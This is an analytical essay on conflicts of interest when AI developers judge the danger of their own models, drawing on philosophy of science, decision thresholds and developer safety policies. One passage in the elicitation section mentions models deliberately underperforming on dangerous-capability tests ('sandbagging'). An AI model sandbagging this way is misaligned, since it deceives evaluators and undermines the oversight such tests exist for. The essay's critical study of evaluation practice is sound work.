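# Conflicts of interest when AI developers judge the danger of their own models

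## Error costs, evidence thresholds and conflicts of interest

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or automating a cyberattack. The results are seldom conclusive by themselves, so someone has to decide whether they are strong enough to treat the model as dangerous. That person can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is judging a model dangerous when it is not, which leads to delay, lost revenue and the loss of whatever good the model would have done in the meantime. A miss is judging a model safe enough when it is dangerous. How much evidence of danger an assessor should require (the evidence threshold) depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss, which cannot be determined from test results.

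In-house evaluators and their managers usually do this weighing at AI developers, and they work for the company that profits from the release. Whether outsiders can rely on their conclusions is still debated in AI governance, but the problem is older than AI. Makers of drugs and industrial chemicals have long tested their own products, and philosophers of science have argued since the middle of the twentieth century about what role values should play in judging evidence.

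### The argument from inductive risk

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the argument its best-known form. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their work. Because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how ethically serious a mistake would be. Rudner compared the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Anyone would want much more confidence in the claim about the drug. He also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic detonation would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever thought about the problem in those terms.

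Rudner's claim applies even to a scientist with no biases, who must still decide what risk of error to run, for example by picking a level of statistical significance. He thought it a frail argument to say only that scientists are human and have biases, and he did not rely on it. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists should only assign probabilities to hypotheses, not accept them. Rudner had already objected that to state a probability is to accept a hypothesis about what the probability is.

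The philosopher Carl Hempel later supplied the term inductive risk for the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that scientists also run this risk earlier, when they choose a method and when they describe and interpret their data. Officials who receive only the conclusion cannot weigh the errors risked at those stages, so scientists have to. Douglas thought ethical considerations matter little where there is almost no chance of being wrong, or where an error would affect nobody outside the field, as in research on atom beams. Neither exception applies to tests for dangerous AI abilities, because their errors would affect the public and, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current tests are not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful capability.

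In a later book, *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas gave the argument a moral basis. Everyone has a general duty to consider the consequences of error when deciding what to do, and she found no good reason to exempt scientists. She restricted values to an indirect role when scientists judge evidence, where they may help settle how much uncertainty is tolerable but may not count as reasons to believe a result. Fagan, reviewing the book, found this persuasive for cases such as chemical risk assessment. But she noted that better evidence reduces uncertainty, and with it the importance of values, so the argument might equally support keeping their role as small as possible. For AI models, that aim is sensible but a long way off, because the tests are still weak.

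### A rule for the evidence threshold

Decision theory turns Rudner's point into arithmetic. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, and suppose for the moment that correct decisions cost nothing. An assessor who holds the model back loses F if the model is in fact harmless, so the expected cost of holding back is (1 − p) × F. An assessor who releases it loses M if the model is dangerous, so the expected cost of release is p × M. Holding back is the cheaper course when p × M exceeds (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

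p > F / (F + M)

The right-hand side is the evidence threshold, expressed as a probability. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 50%, and it falls as a miss becomes worse relative to a false alarm. Medicine has long used the same reasoning. *The threshold model revisited* builds on the work of Pauker and Kassirer, who asked at what probability of disease a doctor should be indifferent between treating a patient and not treating. The rule can also be used to infer from a threshold how much worse someone considers one error than the other. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* points out that a doctor who treats whenever the chance of disease is 5% or more is in effect counting an untreated disease as 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. An AI assessor's threshold also implies such a ratio, even if the assessor never mentions error costs.

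Suppose society loses 1 unit from a false alarm and 99 from a miss. Society's threshold is then 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. The firm that owns the model bears the whole loss from delay, but most of the harm from a dangerous release would fall on other people. If the firm would lose only 9 units from a miss, through lawsuits and lost customers, its threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

Suppose everyone agrees that the probability of danger is 5%. For society, releasing the model has an expected cost of 0.05 × 99 = 4.95 units, and holding it back has an expected cost of 0.95. For the firm, the expected costs are 0.45 and 0.95. Holding the model back is therefore better for society and releasing it is better for the firm, even though everyone agrees on the facts. The same conflict arises at any probability between 1% and 10%, so more careful measurement would remove it only by moving the estimate out of that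 range.

A firm's threshold differs from society's when the firm bears a different share of the harm than of the losses from delay. Even a purely self-interested firm that bore one-eleventh of each would have exactly society's threshold, because only the ratio of the two matters. Unequal shares can in principle also make a firm too cautious. A company that expects a scandal to ruin it, and whose delays mostly inconvenience its users, might hold back models that society would rather have.

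The assumption that correct decisions have no cost can also be wrong. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives an example from cancer diagnosis in which an undetected cancer has a cost of 95 units, a detected and treated cancer 15, and an unneeded intervention 5. Detection therefore saves 80 units rather than 95, and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. Likewise, for an AI model, M should include only the harm that holding the model back would prevent. A developer that expects a rival to release an equally capable model next month can argue that M is small. The argument may be correct, but a developer in a hurry to release its model would also want to believe it.

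F and M also depend on the decision being made. Jeffrey observed that the same confidence in a batch of polio vaccine might justify giving it to monkeys but not to children. Similarly, evidence strong enough to justify offering a model to a few vetted customers may be too weak to justify publishing its weights, the numerical parameters that allow anyone to run it.

### Error costs inside the test

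In practice, evaluators weigh misses against false alarms when they design the test, before they can produce a probability like the 5% above. Suppose an evaluator gives a model ten attempts at a dangerous task. A model that succeeds in 20% of attempts over the long run is a serious concern, and one that succeeds in 2% is not. The evaluator has to decide how many successes will flag the model as dangerous.

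| Test | Chance of flagging a model with a true 20% success rate | Chance of flagging a model with a true 2% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 runs, flag after 1 success | 89% | 18% |
| 10 runs, flag after 3 successes | 32% | about 0.1% |
| 50 runs, flag after 4 successes | 99% | about 2% |

With ten runs, the lenient requirement catches nearly nine in ten of the worrying models but raises many false alarms. The strict one almost eliminates false alarms but misses two-thirds of the worrying models. Douglas made the general point about toxicology that, with any given test, an experimenter can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other, and that reducing both takes a better test. The last row shows the improvement from a better test, which here requires five times as many runs. Better tests can be expensive in toxicology. Douglas cites a figure of roughly $3 million for a single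 two-year cancer study on 200 rats.

If extra runs were free, the firm and society from the earlier example would both choose the fifty-run test. With only ten runs, they would choose different rules. Suppose that one model in fifty has the 20% rate, that the rest have the 2% rate, and that a flag holds a model back. Given society's error costs, the expected cost per model is 0.39 units under the one-success rule and 1.34 under the three-success rule. Given the firm's, it is 0.20 and 0.12, so the firm does better with the three-success rule. If the firm writes that rule into the protocol, the result will reflect how the firm weighs the errors, even if scrupulous staff run the test and score it blind.

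The number of successes is visible in a protocol, but other choices, such as the amount of elicitation, are harder to see from outside. Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into drawing out what a model can do, for instance by trying different prompts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an industry body, warns that a low score may reflect a refusal to answer or deliberate underperformance by the model ("sandbagging") rather than a lack of ability. Evaluators can nearly always try harder. Those who stop early accept more misses, and no formula determines when further effort becomes unreasonable.

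The choice of tasks matters as much. Tests fail when they leave out relevant abilities, cover too narrow a range of conditions, or examine components separately when the danger comes from their combination, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). The evaluator also chooses what kind of assessment to run. The Frontier Model Forum describes three in common use:

- A relative capability assessment compares the new model's scores with those of an older one. If the new model is weaker across the board than a model that the developer already considers safe enough, the developer may clear it on that ground. Any miss in judging the older model then carries over to the new one.
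- A bottleneck assessment tests for a specific skill whose absence, in the opinion of experts, would stop an attacker, such as practical laboratory technique. It is only as good as the experts' view of what the bottlenecks are.
- A threat simulation has people work through a substantial part of an attack scenario, some with the model's help and some without, and compares how often they succeed. It relies less on assumptions about bottlenecks, but it takes more people and more time.

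Some results can be read either way. Douglas's main example is a 1978 study of the pollutant dioxin by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, which became central to regulation. Pathologists have examined the study's slides of rat liver at least three times, first for the original study, then at the request of the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and the paper industry in 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review could not agree on how to classify the abnormalities, so they decided by majority vote. The state of Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after their review. A pathologist who classifies more borderline growths as malignant will miss fewer cancers but raise more false alarms. Blind scoring could not fully remove the problem, because most of the borderline growths were in the livers of heavily dosed rats, which could be identified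 by their visible damage. An AI evaluator faces a similar choice about how to classify a transcript in which the model completes most of a dangerous task and then makes a mistake that a competent person would spot.

The last choice is how to word the verdict. "We found no evidence that the model can do this" and "we cannot rule out that the model can do this" may both be true of the same results, but they invite opposite decisions. Confidence scales are only a partial remedy. In *The Limits of Conventional Justification*, Ohnesorge (2020) relates the philosopher Katie Steele's criticism that the scales the UN's climate panel has used are too coarse to convey the risks of error properly.

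Differences in wording often reflect a disagreement about the evidence threshold, or burden of proof. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes two positions. Righetti holds that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but that one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. He recommends tests that would unambiguously persuade policymakers that a model is risky enough to justify intervention. Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply affirmative evidence of safety, as companies in other high-risk industries do. When tests are weak, most results will neither prove danger nor establish safety, so the two approaches can reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

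### Conflict of interest

If every assessment involves such choices, it matters what the people making them stand to gain. The standard definitions of conflict of interest come from medicine. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1993) defined it as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as financial gain, tends to unduly influence professional judgment about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. The Institute of Medicine, part of the US National Academies, drew on his work for its 2009 report *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice*, which defines a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" of such influence.

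Under both definitions, the conflict is a feature of the situation. The change from "tends to" to "creates a risk" makes this clearer, since a risk can exist even when nothing goes wrong. An evaluator who holds shares in the developer has a conflict of interest from the day she joins, even if every judgment she makes is sound. Pointing this out therefore does not accuse her of bad faith. Good faith would not be enough to protect her from bias, however. The Online Ethics Center notes in *Topics: Conflicts of Interest* that unintentional bias can affect how a study is designed, how data are selected and how results are presented, and that it can be a more serious threat than deliberate misconduct because the people it affects do not know that it has changed their behaviour.

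Money is only one of the secondary interests. The Institute of Medicine's list, which Columbia University repeats in *Conflict of Interest*, also includes professional advancement, recognition for personal achievement, and favours to friends, family, students and colleagues. An evaluator who owns no shares in the firm may still want the respect of the engineers whose launch she would delay. The list also applies to people outside the firm, since someone whose reputation depends on discovering dangers has an interest in finding them.

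### Capability thresholds and who applies them

Most leading developers have published a safety policy that is meant to commit them in advance to acting on signs of danger. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that helped originate such policies, compares twelve of them. Nine contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards or a halt. To set a threshold, a developer works out a threat model, a plausible route from the model to a catastrophe, and identifies the ability that would make that route possible. It then tests its models for that ability. If it finds that a model has reached the threshold, it must strengthen its security or restrict the model's use. Nine of the twelve policies also include conditions under which the developer must stop deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development.

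OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two capability levels. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, and OpenAI may not then deploy it until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A model reaches "Critical" if, for instance, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI then needs safeguards even during development. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in 2026, had a comparable threshold for models able to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use biological or chemical weapons.

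These definitions set a capability threshold but leave open the evidence threshold, which is how sure the developer must be that a model has reached that capability. Some policies settle this indirectly through their wording. Amazon commits to safeguards when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a critical threshold. Read literally, this requires proof of danger, so a 5% or even a 30% chance that a model has crossed the threshold would not trigger the safeguards. Words like "meaningful" and "significantly" leave further room for interpretation. xAI and Magic rely more on numerical benchmarks, which reduce that room, but someone still has to choose the benchmark and the passing score.

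AI developers normally judge the danger of their own models. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they specify the dangerous capabilities beforehand, choose how to assess each model, and use the results to decide on safeguards and further development. The legal texts that METR quotes leave much of this arrangement in place. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, but the developers set those thresholds themselves. The Forum advises companies to separate assessment teams from development teams, which may reduce everyday pressure from colleagues, though both teams still depend on the same firm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that other priorities may override even accurate results when the company decides on deployment.

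There are three main proposals for dealing with this. Disclosure means making public the assessor's interests, the assessor's choices about error, or both. In the worked example, disclosing those choices would show that the firm had applied a threshold of 10%. External deference means that the firm's own staff still assess its models but use error costs or evidence thresholds set by someone outside the firm, such as society's 1%. Separation of roles means giving the testing, the judgment or the release decision to people who do not depend on the firm's profit.

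## Philosophical accounts of what goes wrong when the assessor profits

Company scientists can use Rudner's argument to defend themselves. If every scientist has to weigh the consequences of error before accepting a claim, an in-house evaluator seems to be doing only what all scientists do when she weighs them as her employer would. The maker of a useful plastic could likewise argue that public researchers who accept weak evidence of harm run too high a risk of a false alarm. Wilholt (2009) addressed this difficulty in *Bias and values in scientific research*. He accepted that nobody can separate pure science from all outside influences, but argued that a preference for one result can still make research deficient as research, and not just morally objectionable. Philosophers have since disagreed about what the deficiency is.

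### Direct and indirect roles for values

Douglas argues that values may have only an indirect role in judging evidence, which is to help settle how much is enough. In other decisions, a value may also have a direct role, as itself the reason for a choice. Douglas (2023) points out in *The importance of values for science* that values help decide which projects are worth pursuing and which methods are ethical. In her 2009 book, she also ruled out choosing a question and a method that together settle the answer in advance. An evaluator who concludes that a model is harmless because the launch is next week gives the launch a direct role in judging evidence. Evaluators can also settle the answer in advance by barely prompting the model, so that it is bound to fail a test of dangerous capabilities.

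But lost revenue is a real consequence of a false alarm. The firm discussed earlier had a threshold of 10% when society's was 1%. Its evaluator estimates the probability of danger at 5%, as the evidence supports, and recommends release because a false alarm would be expensive. Revenue has affected only how sure she wants to be, so its role is indirect. The distinction between direct and indirect roles catches wishful thinking, but not an evaluator who is honest about the facts and weighs the errors one-sidedly.

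Douglas can object on other grounds, because the general duty to consider the consequences of error covers consequences for strangers. An evaluator who counts her firm's lost sales in full but ignores most of the harm to the public neglects that duty. This is a good objection, but it rests on a claim about whose losses count rather than on the difference between direct and indirect roles.

The two roles are also hard to tell apart from outside, because either can lead an evaluator to say that the evidence of danger is not yet strong enough. Further tests may reveal the difference. If they raise her estimate of the danger from 5% to 30%, an evaluator with a 10% threshold must recommend holding the model back. If she asks for another round of tests instead, revenue has probably become a reason in its own right. Outsiders can apply this check only if she stated her threshold beforehand and someone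 else can verify her estimate, since she could keep it low by choosing weak tests.

### Other ways to draw the line

Steel and Whyte (2012) proposed a different rule in *Environmental Justice, Values, and Scientific Expertise*. They argued that non-epistemic values, such as profit or public health, must not conflict with epistemic values, such as accuracy, which help scientists reach the truth. The rule applies to the design, interpretation and dissemination of any research that is practically feasible and ethically permissible. A sponsor may therefore choose the cheaper of two equally informative tests, but may not use a less informative test to save money when a better one is practicable.

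Under this rule, an evaluator who barely prompts the model would be at fault whatever her motives. The rule is less useful when two tests are equally informative but err in different directions. It also gives no basis for choosing between a 1% and a 10% threshold, since both are compatible with the same evidence. And when the company decides how much time and computing power a test gets, it can influence what counts as "feasible".

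Some philosophers think the problem comes from allowing non-epistemic values into the judgment of evidence at all. Sikorski (2024) argues that anyone who accepts such values there must also accept funder bias as legitimate, and he takes this as a reason to keep them out. Gregor Betz, whose proposal Ohnesorge discusses, would have scientists hedge their claims until little doubt remains. An evaluator would report, for example, a 5% chance of danger and leave the decision to others, which is good practice when she has a defensible number.

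But caution can also favour the sponsor. Ohnesorge gives the example of vinyl chloride, an ingredient of plastics. In research funded by the Chemical Manufacturers' Association, the epidemiologist Richard Doll left brain cancers out of his calculation of the chemical's death toll, because only the study under review had linked them to the chemical and nobody had tested the link independently. Taken alone, his demand for stronger evidence was reasonable. Toxicologists later overturned his findings and called their initial acceptance a scientific failure. A rule that scientists should assert only what is beyond reasonable doubt would not have identified the mistake.

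Holman and Wilholt (2022), in *The new demarcation problem*, gave the search for a dividing line its current name and sorted past proposals by what they take to make values legitimate. Some philosophers look at which values are involved, and others at the role the values play, their effects on inquiry, or how the research community is organised. The proposals differ partly because they respond to different worries. De Melo-Martin (2024), in *Concerns about Contextual Values in Science and the Legitimate/Illegitimate Distinction*, examined four and accepted two as good reasons for drawing a line, namely that values may distort knowledge and that scientists may impose their values on other people. She rejected the arguments that a line is necessary to preserve public trust or to exclude objectionable values.

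Distortion and imposition can occur separately. The evaluator who estimates a 5% chance of danger and recommends release has distorted nothing, but her firm has imposed its view of an acceptable risk on the people who would suffer the harm. Another evaluator might weigh errors exactly as society does and still misread her data because she wants the launch to succeed. One test is unlikely to detect both faults. *No One Solution to the "New Demarcation Problem"* (2022) reaches a similar view from fifty years of environmental and health policy, where scientists give advice in such varied settings that a single criterion may not suit them all.

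### Wilholt on conventions and trust

Wilholt looks for the fault in the relationship between scientists. He starts from the claim that the aim of finding the truth does not pick out one best method. In *Collaborative Research, Scientific Communities, and the Social Diffusion of Trustworthiness*, Wilholt (2015) imagines giving everyone in Germany a rapid HIV test. About 40,000 of the 80 million people have the virus, and the test detects practically all of them. It also gives false positives to about 240,000 healthy people, so 99.70% of its results are correct. A sham test that always came back negative would be useless, but it would be wrong only about the 40,000 infected people, so 99.95% of its results would be correct. Similarly, an evaluator who declared every AI model safe would almost always be right if dangerous models were rare.

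Wilholt describes a method by three qualities: the reliability of its positive results, the reliability of its negative results, and its power, meaning how many definite results it produces for a given effort. Raising one usually lowers another, and the right balance depends on how much people value correct results and fear mistaken ones.

In his view, research communities settle the balance by convention, much as countries settle which side of the road to drive on. Many fields treat 5% as the highest acceptable significance level. Toxicologists expect an animal experiment to include a positive control, a group given a substance known to cause the effect, to show that the experiment could have detected it. Medical researchers expect clinical trials to be publicly registered before they begin. Another community could reasonably have chosen other rules, but once scientists share a set, each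 can rely on other scientists' results without first investigating those scientists' values.

Wilholt considers research biased when a scientist breaks a research convention, explicit or implicit, to make a preferred result more likely. His main example is industry research that tested a plastics chemical on a strain of rat known to be insensitive to it. He regards such a breach as a failure of inquiry as well as a moral failure, because modern science depends on researchers being able to trust results they have not checked.

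Conventions do not cover every choice, so following the rules is not always enough. Wilholt (2013), in *Epistemic Trust in Science*, distinguishes merely relying on a scientist from trusting her. Trusting her also means counting on her to have the right attitude towards the possible consequences of her work. Ohnesorge explains that, on this view, those who produce a result and those who use it should make approximately the same decisions about the risk of error. Wilholt wrote mainly about trust among scientists. If his condition extends to regulators and the public, it supplies what Douglas's distinction lacked. An evaluator with a 10% threshold does not deserve the trust of people whose threshold is 1%, even if she follows every rule and reports every number correctly, unless she tells them about the difference.

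### Ohnesorge's objections

Ohnesorge objects that Wilholt's definition does not count research as biased when it follows a bad convention. His example comes from Jacob Stegenga's work on drug trials. A new drug first goes through phase 1 trials, and only drugs that appear harmless go on to later phases. Pharmaceutical companies leave an estimated 95% of phase 1 results unpublished. Those results contain evidence about the harms of the drug itself, of chemically similar drugs and, more remotely, of drugs in general, so researchers who cannot see them will underestimate how likely the next drug is to be harmful. Withholding the results breaks no convention, so the companies' research is unbiased by Wilholt's definition, even though the convention works in their favour.

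Ohnesorge also thinks that Wilholt misunderstands how far coordination can justify a rule. He draws a comparison with nineteenth-century physicists, who could define temperature by the expansion of mercury, air or alcohol but at first had no independent way of telling which expanded most evenly. Agreeing on any of them was better than having no standard. Later they tested the substances against one another and found which performed better. In the same way, a convention about error is justified only provisionally, until someone can compare its performance with that of an alternative. Ohnesorge calls this position permissive empiricism.

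Wilholt could answer that every improvement has a drawback. The fifty-run test in the previous section was better than the ten-run tests only because it took more effort, which is the trade-off he describes. The phase 1 results are a better case for Ohnesorge, because the companies already have them. Publishing them would help researchers detect harms without making them any worse at detecting benefits. But Ohnesorge concedes that he is arguing about what would happen if companies published, whereas the physicists had actual comparisons.

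### Reutlinger's evidential account

Reutlinger (2020), in *What is epistemically wrong with research affected by sponsorship bias?*, agrees that biased research is bad as research, but locates the fault in what the researchers claim. They say that their data support a hypothesis when the data do not, or that the support is stronger than it is. In the probabilistic version of his account, evidence E supports a hypothesis H, given background knowledge K, only if:

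P(H | E, K) > P(H | K)

A result is evidence for a hypothesis only if learning it makes the hypothesis more probable than it was before. If an experiment would have produced a reassuring result whether or not the substance was harmful, the result doesn't make it more probable that the substance is safe, and a scientist who presents it as evidence of safety is making a false claim. Reutlinger adds that researchers must take account of all the data from the study. The maker of the arthritis drug Celebrex sponsored a year-long trial, and the published report said that the drug had fewer side effects than older ones. The report used only the first six months of data, and the advantage disappeared over the full year.

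The ten-run AI test from the previous section shows how the account would apply to an in-house evaluator. One model in fifty was dangerous, so the probability of danger before testing is 2%. Under the strict rule, which flags a model only after three successes, a model that passes still has a 1.4% chance of being dangerous. Under the lenient rule, which flags a model after one success, the chance is about 0.3%. An evaluator who uses the strict rule and announces that a pass shows the model is safe greatly overstates her evidence, because two-thirds of the dangerous models would also pass.

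Suppose she reports the 1.4% accurately and recommends release. On Reutlinger's account she is not at fault, because she has made no false claim about the evidence. Yet 1.4%, though below the firm's threshold of 10%, is above society's threshold of 1%. The account is a way to identify distortion, not to decide how much risk is acceptable, and Reutlinger deliberately stays neutral on whether science should be free of non-epistemic values.

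Because of that neutrality, critics and defenders of value-free science can agree that a claim misstates the evidence, and nobody has to establish what the researchers intended, which is usually difficult. Reutlinger also thinks he can explain why a particular convention deserves respect, which Wilholt does not explain. Toxicologists should avoid an insensitive strain of rat because experiments on it provide hardly any evidence about harm, and this would be true even without a convention.

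Claims that are literally true but misleading are a harder problem. Daniel Steel discusses a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents, sponsored by its manufacturer. Serious adverse effects occurred in 11 of the 93 patients who took the drug and in 2 of those who took a placebo, but the article concluded that the drug was "generally well tolerated". Steel notes that this is true if it means only that most patients had no serious adverse effects, but that readers are likely to infer that the drug is safe. Reutlinger replies that in a scientific article the phrase would naturally mean that serious effects were rare and about as common as on placebo, which the data contradict. He is probably right about this phrase, but his reply depends on the phrase having a natural reading, and the wording of AI test results is often too new to have one. For example, a developer that says a model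 offers "limited uplift" to an attacker could mean many things.

### A test case from heart medicine

Drugs for irregular heartbeat are a difficult case for both Wilholt and Reutlinger. After a heart attack, many patients have extra beats of the left ventricle, which are associated with sudden death. Doctors widely prescribed drugs to suppress these beats, believing this would save lives. A randomised trial that began in 1987 counted deaths directly. In April 1989, its investigators stopped testing encainide and flecainide after 56 of 730 patients on those drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo.

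Leefmann's *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (2021) draws on a history by the philosopher Bennett Holman to explain how the drugs won approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the manufacturers organised a conference to decide what the companies would have to prove. The options were to count deaths or to measure the suppression of extra heartbeats, a cheaper substitute. According to Holman, several companies supported the cardiologist who led the expert panel, most speakers favoured the industry's position, and the chairman prevented critical discussion of the substitute. The FDA accepted the substitute, although several of its staff acknowledged that suppressing the extra beats did not guarantee any benefit to patients.

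Leefmann argues that the scientists who then ran the companies' trials reasoned correctly, because their results did support the drugs given the accepted background belief that suppressing extra heartbeats prevented deaths. He concludes that a theory about evidence cannot detect the bias. A defender of Reutlinger could say that the panel made the false claim, because the evidence linking suppression to survival was inconclusive. Leefmann replies that choosing what a trial should measure is partly an ethical decision.

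The defender has a point where experts told doctors that the substitute predicted survival. But Leefmann is right that accepting a cheap measure, knowing it may mislead, is also a decision about how much risk of a miss to take. The case is awkward for Wilholt too, since the companies' scientists followed the agreed standard. Leefmann thinks an account based on the social organisation of science can handle it better because it examines how the experts reached their consensus.

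### What the accounts imply for AI testing

Evaluators of AI models have few conventions to follow. No generally accepted rule comparable to the 5% significance level determines how many attempts a model gets or how hard evaluators should try to draw out its abilities. Wilholt's 2009 definition ties bias to breaking conventions, so under it an evaluator can hardly be biased, whatever test she designs. His later idea of the right attitude still applies to her, but outsiders cannot observe it. New conventions will probably come in large part from people at the developers, who do much of the testing, so the conventions could contain the kind of flaw that concerns Ohnesorge from the time they are adopted.

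Reutlinger's question is how likely a dangerous model would have been to pass the same test, and anyone can ask it without relying on conventions. To answer it, evaluators need to know the test's miss rate, which was given in the worked example. Toxicologists can estimate theirs with a positive control, a substance already known to be toxic. AI evaluators have few or no models that they know could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon, so they often have to guess how many such models their test would miss. This makes it hard to distinguish a false claim about the evidence from an optimistic guess.

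### Bias by industrial selection

So far the discussion has assumed that somebody made a bad judgment. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, used the history of the heart drugs and a mathematical model to argue that a sponsor can bias a whole field without corrupting a single scientist. The mechanism resembles natural selection and requires only a few ordinary conditions:

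1. Scientists honestly disagree about methods, and some methods are more likely than others to produce results that suit the sponsor.
2. The sponsor gives money to scientists who already use those methods. It does not ask them to change anything.
3. The money lets them run more studies, so their results make up a larger share of the evidence that everyone reads.
4. Universities and journals reward productive scientists. Those scientists train more students and fill more posts, and their methods spread.

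A simplified example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that half the scientists in a field measure deaths and find in favour of a drug 20% of the time, while the other half measure a substitute and find in favour 80% of the time. A sponsor funds the second group so that each member completes three times as many studies as a member of the first. In each round of hiring, a fifth of the scientists retire and new hires replace them, divided between the two methods in proportion to the number of studies each has produced.

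| Stage | Scientists who use the substitute | Studies that use the substitute | Studies that favour the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sponsorship | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Sponsorship begins | 50% | 75% | 65% |
| After 5 rounds of hiring | 72% | 88% | 73% |
| After 10 rounds of hiring | 85% | 95% | 77% |

No scientist in the example changes her method, misreports a result or says anything she does not believe. A newcomer who reads the literature after ten rounds will find that most experts and most studies favour the drug, and she can reasonably give that weight.

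A model like this shows that selection can bias a field, but not how often it does. The effect would be weaker if readers knew which methods were lenient and corrected for it, or if hiring committees rewarded something other than output. Selection was also not the only influence in the history of the heart drugs. In Holman's account, the companies also ran marketing campaigns and in some cases hindered the publication of contrary evidence. But the conditions for this kind of bias are common enough to be worrying. Holman and Bruner also warned that independent funding can make matters worse unless it comes with further restrictions, because a public funder that rewards past productivity will tend to choose the scientists whom the company has already made productive.

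The same process could operate inside an AI developer. Managers decide whom to hire and promote, which team gets computing time and which outside contractor gets a second contract. In these decisions, they might favor evaluators who deliver clear answers on schedule. If evaluators who stop early do this more often than those who keep trying new ways to draw out a dangerous ability, lenient methods will spread through the company without anyone choosing leniency.

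Personal integrity is a poor safeguard against a developer selecting evaluators whose methods suit it. An evaluator chosen this way may be sincere, and her employer may never have pressed her to change a result. To detect the selection, an outsider would have to know who chose her, who the other candidates were, and what happened to people whose methods were less convenient. Wilholt similarly argues, though on different grounds, that a research group's trustworthiness depends on how it shares information and deliberates, as well as on the trustworthiness of its members.

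Selection could also work against the company's interests by making its in-house team more alarmed than the average expert. People who worry about dangerous AI may be unusually keen to work on testing for it, and a manager who shares their worries may hire more of them. Again, no one could tell from the team's sincerity whether its selection was balanced.

### The case for trusting company scientists

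Company scientists usually know their product better than anyone else. An AI developer's staff may know what data went into a model, can examine versions without safeguards, and have learned from months of use how to get the best performance out of it. This knowledge can matter more than impartiality if it makes the test much better. In the worked example, suppose an outsider who weighs errors as society does can run the test only ten times and flags a model after one success. The expected loss to society is 0.39 units per model. If the firm can run the test fifty times and flags a model after five successes, the pass mark that best serves its own interests, the expected loss to society is only about 0.04 units.

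The comparison depends on the firm running the better test and acting on the result. It also depends on only employees having access, which is mostly a matter of company policy. If the outsider could also run fifty attempts, she would flag a model after four successes, and the expected cost to society would be about 0.03 units. The firm's advantage in this example comes from its access to the model, not from its stake in the release.

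Professional norms are another reason for trust. Many company scientists trained at universities, publish in the same journals as academics and want the respect of colleagues elsewhere. A scientist known for twisting results may struggle to find another job. In Wilholt's terms, she belongs to a research community as well as a firm, and the community's standards bind her. A company team may also be easier to judge than an academic one if it assesses one model after another, because outsiders could compare its past verdicts with what the models later proved able to do. Wilholt points out that many research groups exist only for a single study and so have no record to examine. Both arguments depend on how much the company publishes, since colleagues cannot punish a breach or check a record they cannot see.

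The lawsuits and lost customers that follow a dangerous release bring a firm's threshold closer to society's. If stricter liability raised the firm's loss per miss from 9 units to 49, its threshold would fall from 10% to 1/(1 + 49), or 2%. This is a stronger reason for trust than good character, because it works even if the firm's staff care only about profit.

However, liability works only for harms that people can trace to the firm, and only up to what the firm can pay. A company worth 30 units cannot lose more than 30, however much damage its model does, so its threshold cannot fall below 1/(1 + 30), or about 3%. Liability therefore does least to correct a firm's judgment about the largest disasters, which are the main reason for testing models for dangerous abilities.

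## The arguments for disclosure, external deference and separation of roles

Where liability falls short, the least intrusive remedy to add is disclosure, because the firm keeps control of the judgment.

### Disclosing interests and disclosing choices

Elliott and Resnik (2014), in *Science, Policy, and the Transparency of Values*, argued for disclosure in response to a dispute about chemicals that interfere with hormones. Eighteen journal editors had criticized the European Commission's reported plans for regulating these chemicals, saying the plans ignored well-established toxicology. An investigation then found that 17 of the 18 had ties to regulated industries. One editor replied that discussing conflicts of interest would distract from the real issue. Elliott and Resnik argued that interests and values inevitably influence scientists, both unconsciously and through decisions about how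 much evidence to require. They concluded that scientists should be as open as possible about their interests and values, since hiding them may damage objectivity as well as public trust.

Disclosing an interest is different from disclosing a choice about what evidence to require. The editors' industry ties gave readers a reason to be suspicious but did not help them decide whether the chemicals have a safe dose, one of the points in dispute. Elliott and Resnik thought the argument would have been clearer if both sides had said what level and kind of evidence they would need before accepting that a safe dose exists. Readers who know this can consider whether they would require the same evidence.

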